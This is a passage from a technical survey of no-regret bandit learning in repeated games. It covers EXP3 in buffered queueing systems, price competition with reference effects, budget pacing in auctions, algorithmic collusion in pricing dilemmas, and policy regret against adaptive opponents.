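EXP3 quickly approached these probabilities. It earned about 0.6062 per round, compared with a lower bound of 0.60625. To measure the remaining error, Palma Foster and Tardos calculated how much probability the queue would have to move between servers to match the prediction. This amount mostly stayed between 0.0001 and 0.01 for the current probabilities and was about 0.0005 for their average over the whole run.

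The current probabilities never stopped fluctuating. Over the last ten million rounds, they were scattered around the predicted mix with no visible trend. This is expected because, as argued earlier for constant learning rates, EXP3 with a fixed γ cannot converge exactly to a mixture of several servers, though it can stay very close to such a mixture if γ is tiny.

A second run, with seven servers whose success rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, gave similar results. The average probabilities ended about 0.001 away from the prediction.

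Palma Foster and Tardos prove where a no-regret learner must end up if it converges, but not that EXP3 converges. A plausible argument suggests that it does. If the probabilities change much more slowly than the buffers empty, EXP3 raises the logarithm of each server's weight at a rate proportional to v(j), which falls as p_j rises. A server that the queue overuses therefore gains weight more slowly than the others. On average, these updates increase Σ_j ρ_j ln(ρ_j + p_j), which has a single peak at the predicted mix. This function acts like the common function in a potential game and rules out cycles like those in Matching Pennies. The argument is not a proof because it ignores random fluctuations.

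In a separate experiment, packets arrived at random instead of always being available. Palma Foster and Tardos set the arrival rate 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015 below the lower bound and ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each value. The average queue grew sharply while EXP3 was learning, then slowly shrank and levelled off. It grew larger and took longer to shrink when the arrival rate was closer to the bound. All the arrival rates were above 0.5, the success rate of the fastest server, so without buffers the queue would have grown forever.

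### What better timing could earn

The queue could do better by spacing out its attempts. Because the chance of acceptance rises more and more slowly with time, a given number of attempts at one server pays most when they are evenly spaced. Palma Foster and Tardos combine this fact with a similar argument across servers to show that no policy with the same feedback can earn more than

1 − (1 − μ_1)(1 − μ_2) … (1 − μ_m).

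For the three servers in the long run, this is 1 − 0.5 · 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.685. To reach it, the queue would have to use the fastest server every 1.67 rounds, which is impossible to do exactly. But a simple schedule comes close. Call the servers A, B and C, from fastest to slowest, and repeat this ten-round sequence:

B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, C, A.

Adding up the chances of acceptance after each gap gives 0.6725 packets per round. The schedule uses A in six rounds out of ten, B in three and C in one, which is similar to EXP3's mix, so almost all of the gain comes from the order in which it uses the servers.

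When the servers are identical, the optimal policy is round robin, which visits them in turn and earns 1 − (1 − μ)^m with m servers. EXP3 is predicted to settle on picking a server uniformly at random. The table uses total odds of about 1.79, the value at which random choice does worst relative to round robin as the number of servers grows.

| Identical servers | Success rate of each | Random choice | Round robin | Ratio |
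|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.642 | 0.808 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.642 | 0.831 | 0.77 |

Palma Foster and Tardos prove that a no-regret learner earns at least about 77% of the optimum, whatever the servers' success rates. The optimum is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and the learner earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ). Dividing the second bound by the first and minimizing over ρ gives about 0.77. In the three-server run, EXP3 earned about 88% of the upper bound and 90% of what the ten-round schedule would earn.

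Finding the best schedule can be hard when payoffs recover in other ways. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022) note in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case exactly. Their efficient algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best long-run payoff. If the payoffs are also concave in the waiting time, as they are here, an earlier algorithm by Immorlica and Kleinberg gets as close to the optimum as the user wants. In the paper's method for a player who does not know the payoffs in advance, the player first estimates how each action's payoff recovers and then follows the schedule computed from these estimates.

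A greedy player needs no such planning. It knows the success rates and always picks the server most likely to be free. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) credits Kleinberg and Immorlica with a guarantee that greedy play earns at least half the optimum when payoffs are concave. In the queueing version, greedy play has no regret, so the 0.77 guarantee also applies to it. With identical servers, greedy play is round robin, which is optimal.

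This example also shows that being myopic does not always hurt. The greedy player considers only the current round, but it tracks how long ago it used each server. EXP3 does not track this, and after a success it becomes slightly more likely to choose the same server in the next round, when that server has had the least time to clear its buffer.

### Why a better fixed mix would not help

The queue's loss could still be partly due to myopia if some other fixed randomisation earned more. Palma Foster and Tardos do not address this directly, but a short calculation rules it out. A queue with fixed probabilities p_j earns

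Σ_j p_j ρ_j / (ρ_j + p_j)

per round. If it raises p_j slightly, its payoff increases at a rate of

ρ_j² / (ρ_j + p_j)² = v(j)².

This rate falls as p_j rises, so the payoff is highest where the rate is the same for every server. If the v(j)² are equal, so are the v(j), and only the mix proportional to the odds makes the v(j) equal. A patient queue, which equalizes v(j)², therefore arrives at the same probabilities as a myopic queue, which equalizes v(j).

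Palma Foster and Tardos's remark about web crawlers leads to the same answer. A crawler revisits web pages to keep its stored copies up to date. In 2018, Azar and colleagues found the fixed visit probabilities that maximise the share of time the copies are fresh, with some pages weighted more than others. Palma Foster and Tardos observe that if each page's weight is proportional to how often it changes, the best probabilities are proportional to the odds. This follows from counting changes. A page's copy goes out of date at a rate equal to the page's rate of change times the share of time the copy is fresh, and the crawler's next visit to that page then succeeds in finding a change. Weighted freshness therefore measures the number of successful visits per round, which is the queue's objective.

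So for a single queue, all of the loss comes from time-independence. Myopia causes the loss in the example without buffers, because a router could stop its queue from growing by switching to another fixed randomisation.

Without buffers, the router that stabilises the system has positive regret, so no-regret learning steers away from this better strategy. With buffers, the better strategy can have negative regret. A queue that alternates between two servers, each with a success rate of 1/3, earns 0.556 per round. Given that history, always using one of them would have earned 1/3 in half of the rounds and 5/9 in the other half, or 0.444 on average. A no-regret learner could therefore alternate, but EXP3 does not learn to do so.

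### With rivals, some myopia returns

When several queues compete, a per-round equilibrium need not be a long-run equilibrium, even if the queues can only use fixed randomisations. In an invented example, two queues always have packets to send, and two servers succeed with probabilities ρ_1 = 0.5 and ρ_2 = 0.2. If at least one queue sends to server j in a fraction s_j of rounds, the server's buffer is empty at the start of a fraction ρ_j/(ρ_j + s_j) of rounds. When both queues send to a server with an empty buffer, each is equally likely to have its packet accepted.

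In one per-round equilibrium, both queues use the fast server in 75.4% of rounds. Attempts at either server then succeed 32.1% of the time, so each queue clears 0.3214 packets per round. If only one queue raised its use of the fast server to 84% of rounds, it would clear 0.3239 packets per round.

The queue gains because it blocks itself less at the fast server. Its rival sends packets there in most rounds and would probably have filled the buffer if the queue had not. The rival seldom uses the slow server, so a packet the queue finds there is more likely to be its own. But after the change, the queue's attempts succeed 31.8% of the time at the fast server and 35.5% at the slow one, so it has regret, and a learner like EXP3 would move back towards the slow server.

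In this example, the queue would gain less than 1% from the better mix, and the loss from poor timing is probably much larger. Abel and colleagues' simulations show that EXP3 approaches per-round equilibria of this kind, but they do not measure how much a patient queue could gain by deviating.

### How much capacity do the queues need?

Stability does not require the queues to settle. Abel and colleagues proved that the expected backlog stays bounded if the servers' total capacity is more than three times the total arrivals, every queue receives fewer than 0.5 packets per round, and every queue has low regret with high probability.

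Their proof divides time into long windows. If every server has a packet for at least half of a window, the servers together use at least half of their capacity. If some server is empty for more than half of the window, any queue could have used that server in those rounds, so a queue that has packets throughout and low regret must clear at least about half a packet per round, which is more than it receives. Abel and colleagues also found an example that needs a capacity factor of 2, in which a queue with an arrival rate of 0.5 chooses uniformly among many slow servers. They did not know whether the required factor was 2, 3 or something in between.

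Palma Foster and Tardos closed the gap. If no queue receives more than λ_max packets per round, the system is stable whenever

Σ_i λ_i < (1 − λ_max) Σ_j μ_j.

This corresponds to a capacity factor of 1/(1 − λ_max), which is 2 when λ_max is 0.5. No smaller factor works for every system.

Instead of fixing a threshold at half the window, they let b be the share of rounds in which the least busy server has a packet. In the other rounds, that server would have accepted a packet from anyone. The longest queue, if it has no regret, therefore clears at least 1 − b packets per round and grows by at most λ_max − (1 − b). Every server is busy at least a share b of the time. If λ is the total arrival rate and μ the total service rate, the total backlog grows by at most λ − bμ per round. Now add μ times the length of the longest queue to the total backlog. This sum grows by at most

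λ − bμ + μ(λ_max − 1 + b) = λ − (1 − λ_max)μ

per round. The unknown b cancels, and the right side is negative under the condition above. The theorem of Pemantle and Rosenthal about sequences that fall on average then keeps the mean backlog bounded.

In the test with three equal queues and success rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the condition holds up to an arrival rate of about 0.286 per queue, or 71% of total capacity. EXP3 kept the backlog under control up to about 90% of capacity, beyond the range covered by the worst-case guarantee.

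To show that the factor is exact, Palma Foster and Tardos again use one queue that chooses at random among many identical slow servers. Round robin would need much less capacity in the same systems, according to the formula for identical servers. The table gives total capacity divided by arrivals.

| Packets the queue receives per round | Random choice | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
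| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.01 |

The factor for random choice can exceed 2, the factor for no-regret routers without buffers, but the two measure different things. The factor without buffers compares the servers with what a coordinator would need if each packet had to get through in the round it is sent. The factor for random choice compares arrivals with the servers' total capacity, however slow the individual servers are. For example, without buffers, five servers with success rates of 0.2 cannot stabilise a queue that receives 0.3 packets per round, but with buffers they have more than twice the capacity that the theorem requires.

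The guarantee also holds no matter how a server chooses among the packets it receives. Without buffers, choosing packets at random could be disastrous, as it was for the busy router in the example with a million routers. Almost all the slow servers there were idle at any given time, but a packet sent to one of them had less than a 1% chance of getting through. With a buffer, an idle server would accept the packet and keep trying to process it until it succeeded. The busy router could then spread its packets over the idle servers, and would have regret if it did not.

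## What happens in price competition, budgeted auctions and social dilemmas?

When firms compete for customers who remember past prices, simple learners also settle on a per-round equilibrium, with lower prices than patient firms would charge. In auctions with budgets, a bidder that steers its spending towards a target can come close to a long-run equilibrium instead, but EXP3 has no such target. When only what the other player has learned carries over between rounds, EXP3 ends up at or near the equilibrium of the one-shot game, while learners that don't randomise can end up cooperating.

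| Game | What carries over | What the learner sees | Learning rule | Where play goes | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing, customers with memory | Customers' price expectations | Slope of its own revenue | Small steps uphill | One pair of prices | Per-round |
| Auctions, varying values | Remaining budget | Its own value and payment | Bid less after overspending | May never settle | Long-run only under extra assumptions |
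| Auctions, equally valuable items | Remaining budget | Its own payment | Bid less after overspending | Nearly equal bids | Long-run, approximately |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival's learning | Its own payoff | EXP3 | Defection | Both |
| Pricing, customers without memory | The rival's learning | Its own profit | EXP3 | At or near the one-shot equilibrium price | Per-round |

### Customers who remember past prices

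Customers often judge a price against what they are used to paying, which economists call the reference price. Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2020), in *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects*, studied two firms that set prices in every round. Firm i's demand is

d_i = A_i − b_i p_i + c_i p_j + g_i r,

where p_i is its own price, p_j is its rival's price, r is the reference price and the other letters are positive constants. A high reference price makes the current price look like a bargain. After each round, customers update their expectations to

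r(t+1) = a · r(t) + (1 − a)(θ_1 p_1 + θ_2 p_2).

The weights θ_1 and θ_2 add up to 1 and measure how visible each firm is. The memory parameter a lies between 0 and 1, and empirical estimates typically range from 0.47 to 0.925. Half the effect of a past price fades in about one round at the lower end of that range and about nine rounds at the upper end.

The firms know neither the demand formula nor the reference price. After each round, a firm learns only how its revenue in that round would have changed if its price had been slightly higher. It raises its price if revenue would have risen and lowers it if revenue would have fallen. This rule is the simplest form of online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that Golrezaei and colleagues analyse.

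They ask whether prices reach a "stable Nash equilibrium", a per-round equilibrium with two conditions. Each firm's price must maximise its revenue in the current round, given the rival's price and the reference price. The reference price must also equal the weighted average of the two prices, so that it stays constant.

Prices converge to this point if the step sizes never increase, shrink to zero, and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as steps of 1/t do. The theorem also requires the equilibrium to lie strictly inside the allowed price range. Each b_i must be at least c_1 + c_2 plus the larger of g_1 and g_2, which means demand must respond strongly to a firm's own price. If each b_i is at least twice that sum, suitable steps of order 1/t make the squared distance to equilibrium shrink in proportion to 1/t. If each b_i is more than twice the sum, suitable constant steps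 give faster convergence, and the bound on the squared distance shrinks to (1 + a)/2 of its previous value each round.

In one of the paper's examples, the step sizes determine whether prices reach their equilibrium values of 1.41 and 1.28. With steps of 1/t, prices reach them within about 20 rounds. With steps of 0.1/t², prices stop at 1.21 and 1.18 because the steps shrink too fast to cover the remaining distance. With a constant step of 0.6, prices oscillate forever.

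The proof treats the reference price as the price of a third firm, called "nature", which runs the same algorithm with a constant step of 1 − a. This turns a game with a state into a three-player game without one. The limit is myopic because each firm in the three-player game takes nature's price as given, ignoring the effect of its own price on what customers come to expect.

### What patient firms would charge

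Golrezaei and colleagues' equations can be used to compare the limit with what forward-looking firms would choose, though they do not make this comparison themselves. At the stable equilibrium, a slightly higher price leaves a firm's revenue in the current round almost unchanged. But if the firm keeps its price higher by a small amount x, the reference price eventually rises by θ_i x, which raises demand by g_i θ_i x and revenue by about g_i θ_i p_i x. Each firm would therefore gain in the long run by charging more.

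In the example above, the long-run equilibrium prices are 1.45 and 1.31, only slightly above the per-round prices of 1.41 and 1.28. A firm that switched alone would gain less than 0.05%. If both moved to the long-run equilibrium, their revenues would rise by about 0.5% and 1%.

Myopia can be much more costly when customers care more about the reference price. Guo, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand*, gave each product its own reference price r_i, which is a running average of that product's past prices. A customer's average utility from product i is

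u_i = k_i − b_i p_i + g_i (r_i − p_i),

and the product's market share is exp(u_i) / (1 + exp(u_1) + exp(u_2)). The 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. Each firm follows the slope of the logarithm of its revenue. With diminishing steps, prices and reference prices converge to a unique equilibrium, at a rate of order 1/t if the steps shrink appropriately in proportion to 1/t. Guo and colleagues define this equilibrium from the single-period game, so it is again a per-round equilibrium.

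If d_i is firm i's market share, its price at a per-round equilibrium inside the allowed range is

p_i = 1 / ((b_i + g_i)(1 − d_i)).

In the long run, r_i converges to p_i and the last term of the utility goes to zero. A patient firm would therefore replace b_i + g_i with b_i in this formula. As an invented example, let k_i = 2 and b_i = g_i = 1 for both firms. Myopic learners settle at a price of 0.88, which is better for customers than the long-run equilibrium price of 1.60. If one firm alone raised its price from 0.88 to 1.43, it would eventually earn about 15% more, and if both firms charged 1.60, each would earn about 59% more.

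Neither theorem covers EXP3, which chooses from a fixed list of prices and receives only the revenue from the price it charged. Golrezaei and colleagues note that a firm could estimate the slope by changing its price slightly. With reference prices, the firm would test the second price after customers' expectations and the rival's price had moved, so the estimate would contain error. In the logit model, a firm can calculate the slope from its own sales, but only because it knows b_i and g_i. EXP3 would probably be just as myopic, since it also responds only to revenue in the current round, but it is unproven whether its prices would settle.

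### How budgets change the bidding problem

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest competing bid, bidding the item's full value is the best choice in any single round, but it can be a bad choice over many rounds if the bidder has a limited budget.

Suppose a bidder has a budget of 100,000 for a million auctions and values each item at 1. The highest competing bid is 0.9 in a random half of the auctions and 0.2 in the rest. If the bidder always bids 1, it wins every auction and gains an average of 0.45 per round, but its money runs out after about 182,000 rounds, when its total gain is about 82,000. If it always bids 0.5, it wins only the cheap items and gains an average of 0.4 per round, but its money lasts to the end and its total gain is about 400,000.

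EXP3 would come to favour bidding 1 if it learned before the money ran out. A bidder that always bid 1 would also have no external regret with the history held fixed, because no other bid would have earned more per round while it had money, and no bid could have won anything afterwards.

Researchers who study these auctions therefore use a different comparison. They calculate what the bidder would have earned by scaling all its values down by one fixed factor from the start, including how its budget would have developed. But *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret by this measure if prices may follow any pattern, and attributes this to the "spend-or-save dilemma".

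For example, suppose a bidder wants to win as many of 200 auctions as possible with a budget of 25 and values each item at 1. The first 100 items cost 0.5 each. The last 100 either all cost 0.25 each or all cost more than the bidder is willing to pay. The best fixed bid wins 100 items in the first case and 50 in the second. A bidder that spends a share x of its budget in the first half wins 50x fewer items than the best fixed bid in the first case and 50(1 − x) fewer in the second. At least one of these shortfalls is 25 or more, and both grow in proportion to the number of auctions.

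### How pacing works

Pacing rules avoid the dilemma by aiming to spend the budget evenly. If the budget is B and there are T rounds, the target is ρ = B/T per round. In the rule that Gaitonde and colleagues analyse, which Balseiro and Gur introduced, a bidder with value v bids v/(1 + μ). After paying z, which is 0 if it loses, it changes μ to

μ − ε(ρ − z)

and keeps the result between 0 and an upper limit. Overspending raises μ and lowers future bids, while underspending does the opposite. In the example with a million auctions, ρ is 0.1. The bidder starts by bidding 1 and overspends, so μ rises until the bid drops below 0.9. From then on, the bidder wins only the cheap items and spends an average of exactly 0.1 per round.

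The rule needs only bandit feedback, since the bidder uses its own value and payment, not its rivals' bids. But it also uses the size of the budget and the number of rounds, which plain EXP3 doesn't use.

According to Gaitonde and colleagues, Balseiro and Gur proved in 2019 that, under assumptions similar to strong convexity, bidders who all use this rule in second-price auctions converge to an equilibrium in which each uses the best fixed multiplier for its budget. Balseiro and Gur also showed, according to Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, that a small bidder in a large market can gain little by abandoning the rule. In that case, pacing leads approximately to a long-run equilibrium. A large bidder could still gain by draining its rivals' budgets.

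### What bidders can achieve without converging

Finding a pure equilibrium among paced bidders in second-price auctions is PPAD-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that does not depend on convergence. It concerns "liquid welfare", the sum of the values bidders receive, with each bidder's total capped at its budget. If every bidder uses the pacing rule, expected liquid welfare over T rounds is at least half of the best achievable, minus an error that grows only like √(T log T). Bidders' values may be correlated within a round but must be independent across rounds. The result covers both second-price auctions and first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

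A rough argument explains the factor of 2. When μ is 0, a bidder bids its full value, so it loses an item only if someone else pays at least that much. When μ stays above 0, the bidder spends at about its target rate, and its budget caps how much more liquid welfare it could have contributed. The best possible welfare is therefore at most the welfare achieved plus the total payments. Since no bidder pays more than its budget or the value it receives, the payments cannot exceed the welfare achieved.

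This stability result resembles the factor-of-two theorem for queues, but it applies to a specific learning rule, not to all learners with low regret. Gaitonde and colleagues show that low regret alone does not guarantee any fixed share of the best liquid welfare. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) shows that the auction format matters. It assumes that each bidder earns at least 1/κ of what the best fixed multiplier would have earned. In first-price auctions, the best liquid welfare is then at most κ + 1/2 + O(1/κ) times the amount achieved. In second-price auctions, the loss can be arbitrarily large even if κ = 1.

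An individual paced bidder's total regret against the best fixed multiplier is of order T^(3/4) if competing bids come from the same distribution in every round. If competing bids can change in any way, Gaitonde and colleagues compare the bidder with a sequence of multipliers that spends exactly ρ on average in each round. Regret per round then vanishes as long as this sequence does not change too much. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to strategies that do not have to stay within a budget in every round.

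A rival that understands the rule could try to exploit it. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, show that such a rival may do best by dividing the game into two phases, for example overspending in one and underspending in the other. No fixed randomisation can match this. They prove that against a paced bidder in a second-price auction, the rival's total value is at most that of the best two-phase plan, plus an error of order T^(2/3). The theorem requires that the paced bidder's positive values are never tiny compared with the rival's, because otherwise the rival can profit from the time the paced bidder needs to adjust.

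### When every item is worth the same

The strongest equilibrium result applies to bidders who only want to win as often as possible. In the rule that Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues propose, bidder i adjusts its bid b directly after paying p:

b(t+1) = b(t) + η(ρ_i − p(t)).

Money is measured in units that make the bidders' targets ρ_i add up to 1. With η = 1/√T, a bidder that starts by bidding ρ_i wins at least ρ_i T − 3√T of the T auctions, whatever the others do within their budgets. For example, a bidder with a quarter of all the money wins at least 247,000 of a million auctions.

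If every bidder uses the rule, their guaranteed shares add up to almost all the auctions. A bidder that switched to any other strategy, even one that changed over time, could win only a few more auctions, because the others would still win their guaranteed shares. The bidders are therefore approximately in a long-run equilibrium.

In first-price auctions, the current bids also converge, and after an initial period of order √T log T rounds they all stay within order η of 1. If the budgets are equal, the bidders soon win in strict rotation. When there are two bidders and both bids are near 1, the winner pays about 1, so its bid falls by about η/2, while the loser's bid rises by η/2. The loser therefore wins the next auction.

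Advertisers may prefer an even rotation because it spreads their ads out. In *Learning in Budgeted Auctions with Spacing Objectives* (2024), the value of a win is a concave function of the time since the last one, much like the payoff of a buffered server. When prices vary at random, a fixed bidding policy that ignores the time since the last win earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum in the long run. In some cases it falls at least 10% short. Winning at exactly regular intervals can earn even less, because the bidder cannot wait for a low price.

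### Why randomness prevents cooperation

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, payoffs depend only on the current actions, so the rival's learning is the only thing that carries over from one round to the next. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) describe the game in *The Illusion of Collusion* as two sellers who each choose a high or low price. Each earns R if both choose high and P if both choose low. If they choose differently, the low-priced seller earns 1 and the other earns 0. Since 1 > R > P > 0, the low price always earns more in the current round, but both sellers earn more if they both price high than if they both price low.

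Each seller sees only its own payoffs. Let s_H be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which its rival also chose high, and s_L the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also chose low. The seller's average payoffs are then R · s_H for the high price and 1 − (1 − P) · s_L for the low one. The high price looks better if

R · s_H + (1 − P) · s_L > 1.

If the rival chooses high in a share q of rounds, independently of the seller's choice, then s_H = q and s_L = 1 − q, and the left side is always below 1. Cooperation can therefore look better only if the sellers' choices coincide more often than they would by chance.

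Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms can produce such coincidences. They add a bonus for rarely tried actions to each action's average payoff, then choose the action with the highest total. Two identical deterministic copies make the same choice in every round, so neither observes the payoff from undercutting the other. Each compares only the payoff when both price high (R) with the payoff when both price low (P), and settles on the high price.

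Douglas and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how much randomness remains:

- **Deterministic algorithms**, such as two identical UCB learners, always end up cooperating.
- **Algorithms whose randomness fades** sometimes do. If both sellers choose at random for a while and then commit to the price with the higher average payoff, the chance of cooperation is 25% after one random round, and an upper bound on it falls exponentially as the random phase gets longer.
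- **Algorithms that always keep some randomness** end up at the low price, provided that both sellers' probabilities converge. Learners that explore in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise choose the best average payoff always do so.

EXP3 with a fixed exploration rate belongs in the last group if its probabilities converge. Its regret guarantee gives a more direct argument, without requiring convergence. The high price earns less than the low one in every round, by at least the smaller of 1 − R and P, whatever the rival does. Each round at the high price adds at least this much to the seller's regret, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses it must shrink toward zero. With R = 0.8 and P = 0.2, the regret bound for a tuned EXP3 learner implies that it chooses the high price in at most about 1.5% of a million rounds on average.

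Mutual low pricing is also a long-run equilibrium between two EXP3 learners, because neither could get the other to cooperate by pricing high itself. The regret argument holds even against a rival that rewards cooperation, such as one playing tit-for-tat.

### When sellers can choose among many prices

With more than two prices, the best price depends on what the rival charges, so a single comparison is no longer enough. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) analyses "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action if its average payoff against the rivals' past play is clearly lower than another's. Some versions of EXP3 with slowly fading exploration are mean-based.

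Bichler and colleagues prove that such learners eventually stop using any action that repeated elimination of dominated actions removes. In one of their examples, two sellers have no costs and choose from 21 prices between 0 and 1. Each seller's demand is 0.48, minus 0.9 times its own price, plus 0.6 times the other seller's price.

A price below 0.25 or above 0.60 is never the best choice, whatever the rival charges. Once both sellers have learned this, only prices from 0.35 to 0.45 are worth considering. After another step, only 0.40 remains, the one-shot equilibrium price. In the three symmetric demand models the theorem covers, play always ends at or very close to the equilibrium price, and the sellers' current probabilities of choosing each price converge, as does their average play.

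Bichler and colleagues also tested algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover, including EXP3 with a fixed exploration rate. They ran each pairing of algorithms ten times for 250,000 rounds. EXP3's prices ended up near the one-shot equilibrium. Prices stayed well above it only when UCB played against itself, and those results varied greatly between runs. In most pairings of different algorithms, prices were competitive.

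Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a patient seller could exploit a rival that learns this way, because the rival raises its price when the seller does. If prices in the example could take any value, a seller that kept its price at 0.457 would eventually lead its rival to charge 0.419, and would then earn 1.6% more than at the equilibrium. So if the rival's learned weights count as part of the state, the one-shot equilibrium is no longer a long-run equilibrium.

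### Giving EXP3 separate weights for each state

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, tested a version of EXP3 that observes a state and keeps a separate set of weights for each possible state. In the simulation, a shopping platform chooses how to rank products, and six sellers choose how much to bid for a good position and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions. An AI shopping agent with fixed biases, such as favouring products near the top, then picks a product. The state is the sellers' average bid and average tailoring over the past 100 rounds, each sorted into four levels, giving 16 possible states.

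This makes the learner's behaviour depend on the past, but the learner remains myopic because after each round it updates only the weights for the current state, using only the current payoff. The state does not directly affect payoffs, so it matters only as a clue to what the others may do next.

Affonso measured the extra harm to consumers when the platform and sellers learned together, beyond the sum of the effects of each learning alone. Over 100 trials of 20,000 rounds with an exploration rate of 0.1, this extra harm was 12.5 percentage points for EXP3 (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 13.3), and it was positive in every trial. For Q-learning, which also estimates future payoffs, it was 19.7 points.

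Affonso suggests that EXP3's heavier exploration may have kept it from fully converging, and the simulation's settings support this. The platform has 32 actions and earns between 0 and 0.3 per round, which the simulation rescales to a range of 0.1. Even if one action always earned the maximum and another nothing, the difference between the logarithms of their weights would grow by an average of only 0.1 · 0.1/32, or about 0.0003, per round. Over 20,000 rounds, this adds up to 6.25, divided among all the states that occur. If play were spread evenly over the 16 states, the better action's weight would typically be only about 1.5 times the other's. The platform may still have been choosing almost at random when the trials ended, so the harm measured in them is weak evidence of which equilibrium, if any, EXP3 would eventually reach.

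## Can a different measure of regret make a learner take the future into account?

A learner can take the future into account if it judges each action over many rounds instead of one. This works when the effects of past actions fade quickly, for example against an opponent with a short memory. It can fail when early mistakes are permanent or when the opponent is learning too. Researchers have not shown that any such rule leads to a long-run equilibrium in general when every player uses it and sees only its own payoffs.

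### Playing against tit-for-tat

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. One player plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3 per round, while constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every round after. But defecting earns more in any single round, 5 instead of 3 when tit-for-tat cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when it defects. With the history held fixed, the constant cooperator therefore has a regret of 2 per round and the constant defector has none, so EXP3 learns to defect.

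Now suppose the player keeps the same action for ten rounds at a time and compares the totals.

| Action in the previous block | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 14 |
| Defect | 27 | 10 |

The previous block affects only the first round of the next one, and cooperation has the higher payoff in both rows, so a learner that compares blocks will learn to cooperate. Blocks of three rounds would be long enough. With two rounds, both actions earn 6 after a cooperating block.

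### Policy regret and a block version of EXP3

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to account for such reactions. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t after the player has chosen a_1, …, a_t. Then

PolicyRegret(T) = max_j Σ_t u_t(j, …, j) − E[Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t)].

The first term is what the player would have earned by choosing j in every round, with the opponent reacting to those choices. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects has a policy regret of 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4, and one who always cooperates has none.

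No bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret per round vanishes against every opponent with unlimited memory, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved. But if payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous m, they can convert any no-regret bandit algorithm into one with vanishing policy regret per round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, explain that the conversion divides the game into blocks longer than m. For EXP3, it can work like this:

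1. Draw an action from EXP3's probabilities and play it for a block of τ rounds.
2. Ignore the payoffs from the first m rounds of the block and average the rest.
3. Update EXP3's weights as if this average were the payoff from a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, earlier blocks no longer affect the payoffs. If the rule that turns actions into payoffs is fixed in advance, as it is for tit-for-tat, the averages therefore satisfy the conditions of EXP3's usual bound. There are T/τ blocks, and each unit of regret in a block's average costs at most τ in total payoff. The ignored rounds cost at most m per block. Policy regret is therefore at most

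2.63 √(τTK ln K) + mT/τ.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the best block length is about 75. The regret bound is then about 0.04 per round for payoffs between 0 and 1, or 0.2 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, this learner earns an average of at least 2.8 per round. EXP3's external regret bound over the same number of rounds is about 0.003 per round, so accounting for the opponent's reactions makes the guarantee about 13 times weaker.

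### Why no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate

In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied a player who incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes action. They proved that the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The extra loss depends only on the current and previous actions, so the setting is a case of an opponent with a one-round memory. The block method's rate is therefore essentially the best possible.

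The proof uses payoffs that follow a random walk. Suppose one of two actions always has a payoff ε higher than the other, but both payoffs drift up and down together. The player cannot usefully compare payoffs from distant rounds, so it learns about the difference mainly by switching. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² switches and reduces the player's total payoff by about 1/ε². A player that doesn't detect it may lose about εT. Both losses are about T^(2/3) when ε is T^(−1/3).

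A player that sees every action's payoff can compare actions without switching, which reduces the regret to order √T. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves that, even with this extra information, the T^(2/3) lower bound still holds against opponents with bounded memory in general. It also shows that if payoffs are independent from round to round, a bandit learner with switching costs can get close to √T regret using only about log log T switches.

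### When a player cannot have both kinds of low regret

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In their simplest game, the player chooses 0 or 1. If it chose 1 in both of the last two rounds, choosing 1 again gives a reward of ½ and choosing 0 gives 1. In every other situation, both actions give a reward of 0.

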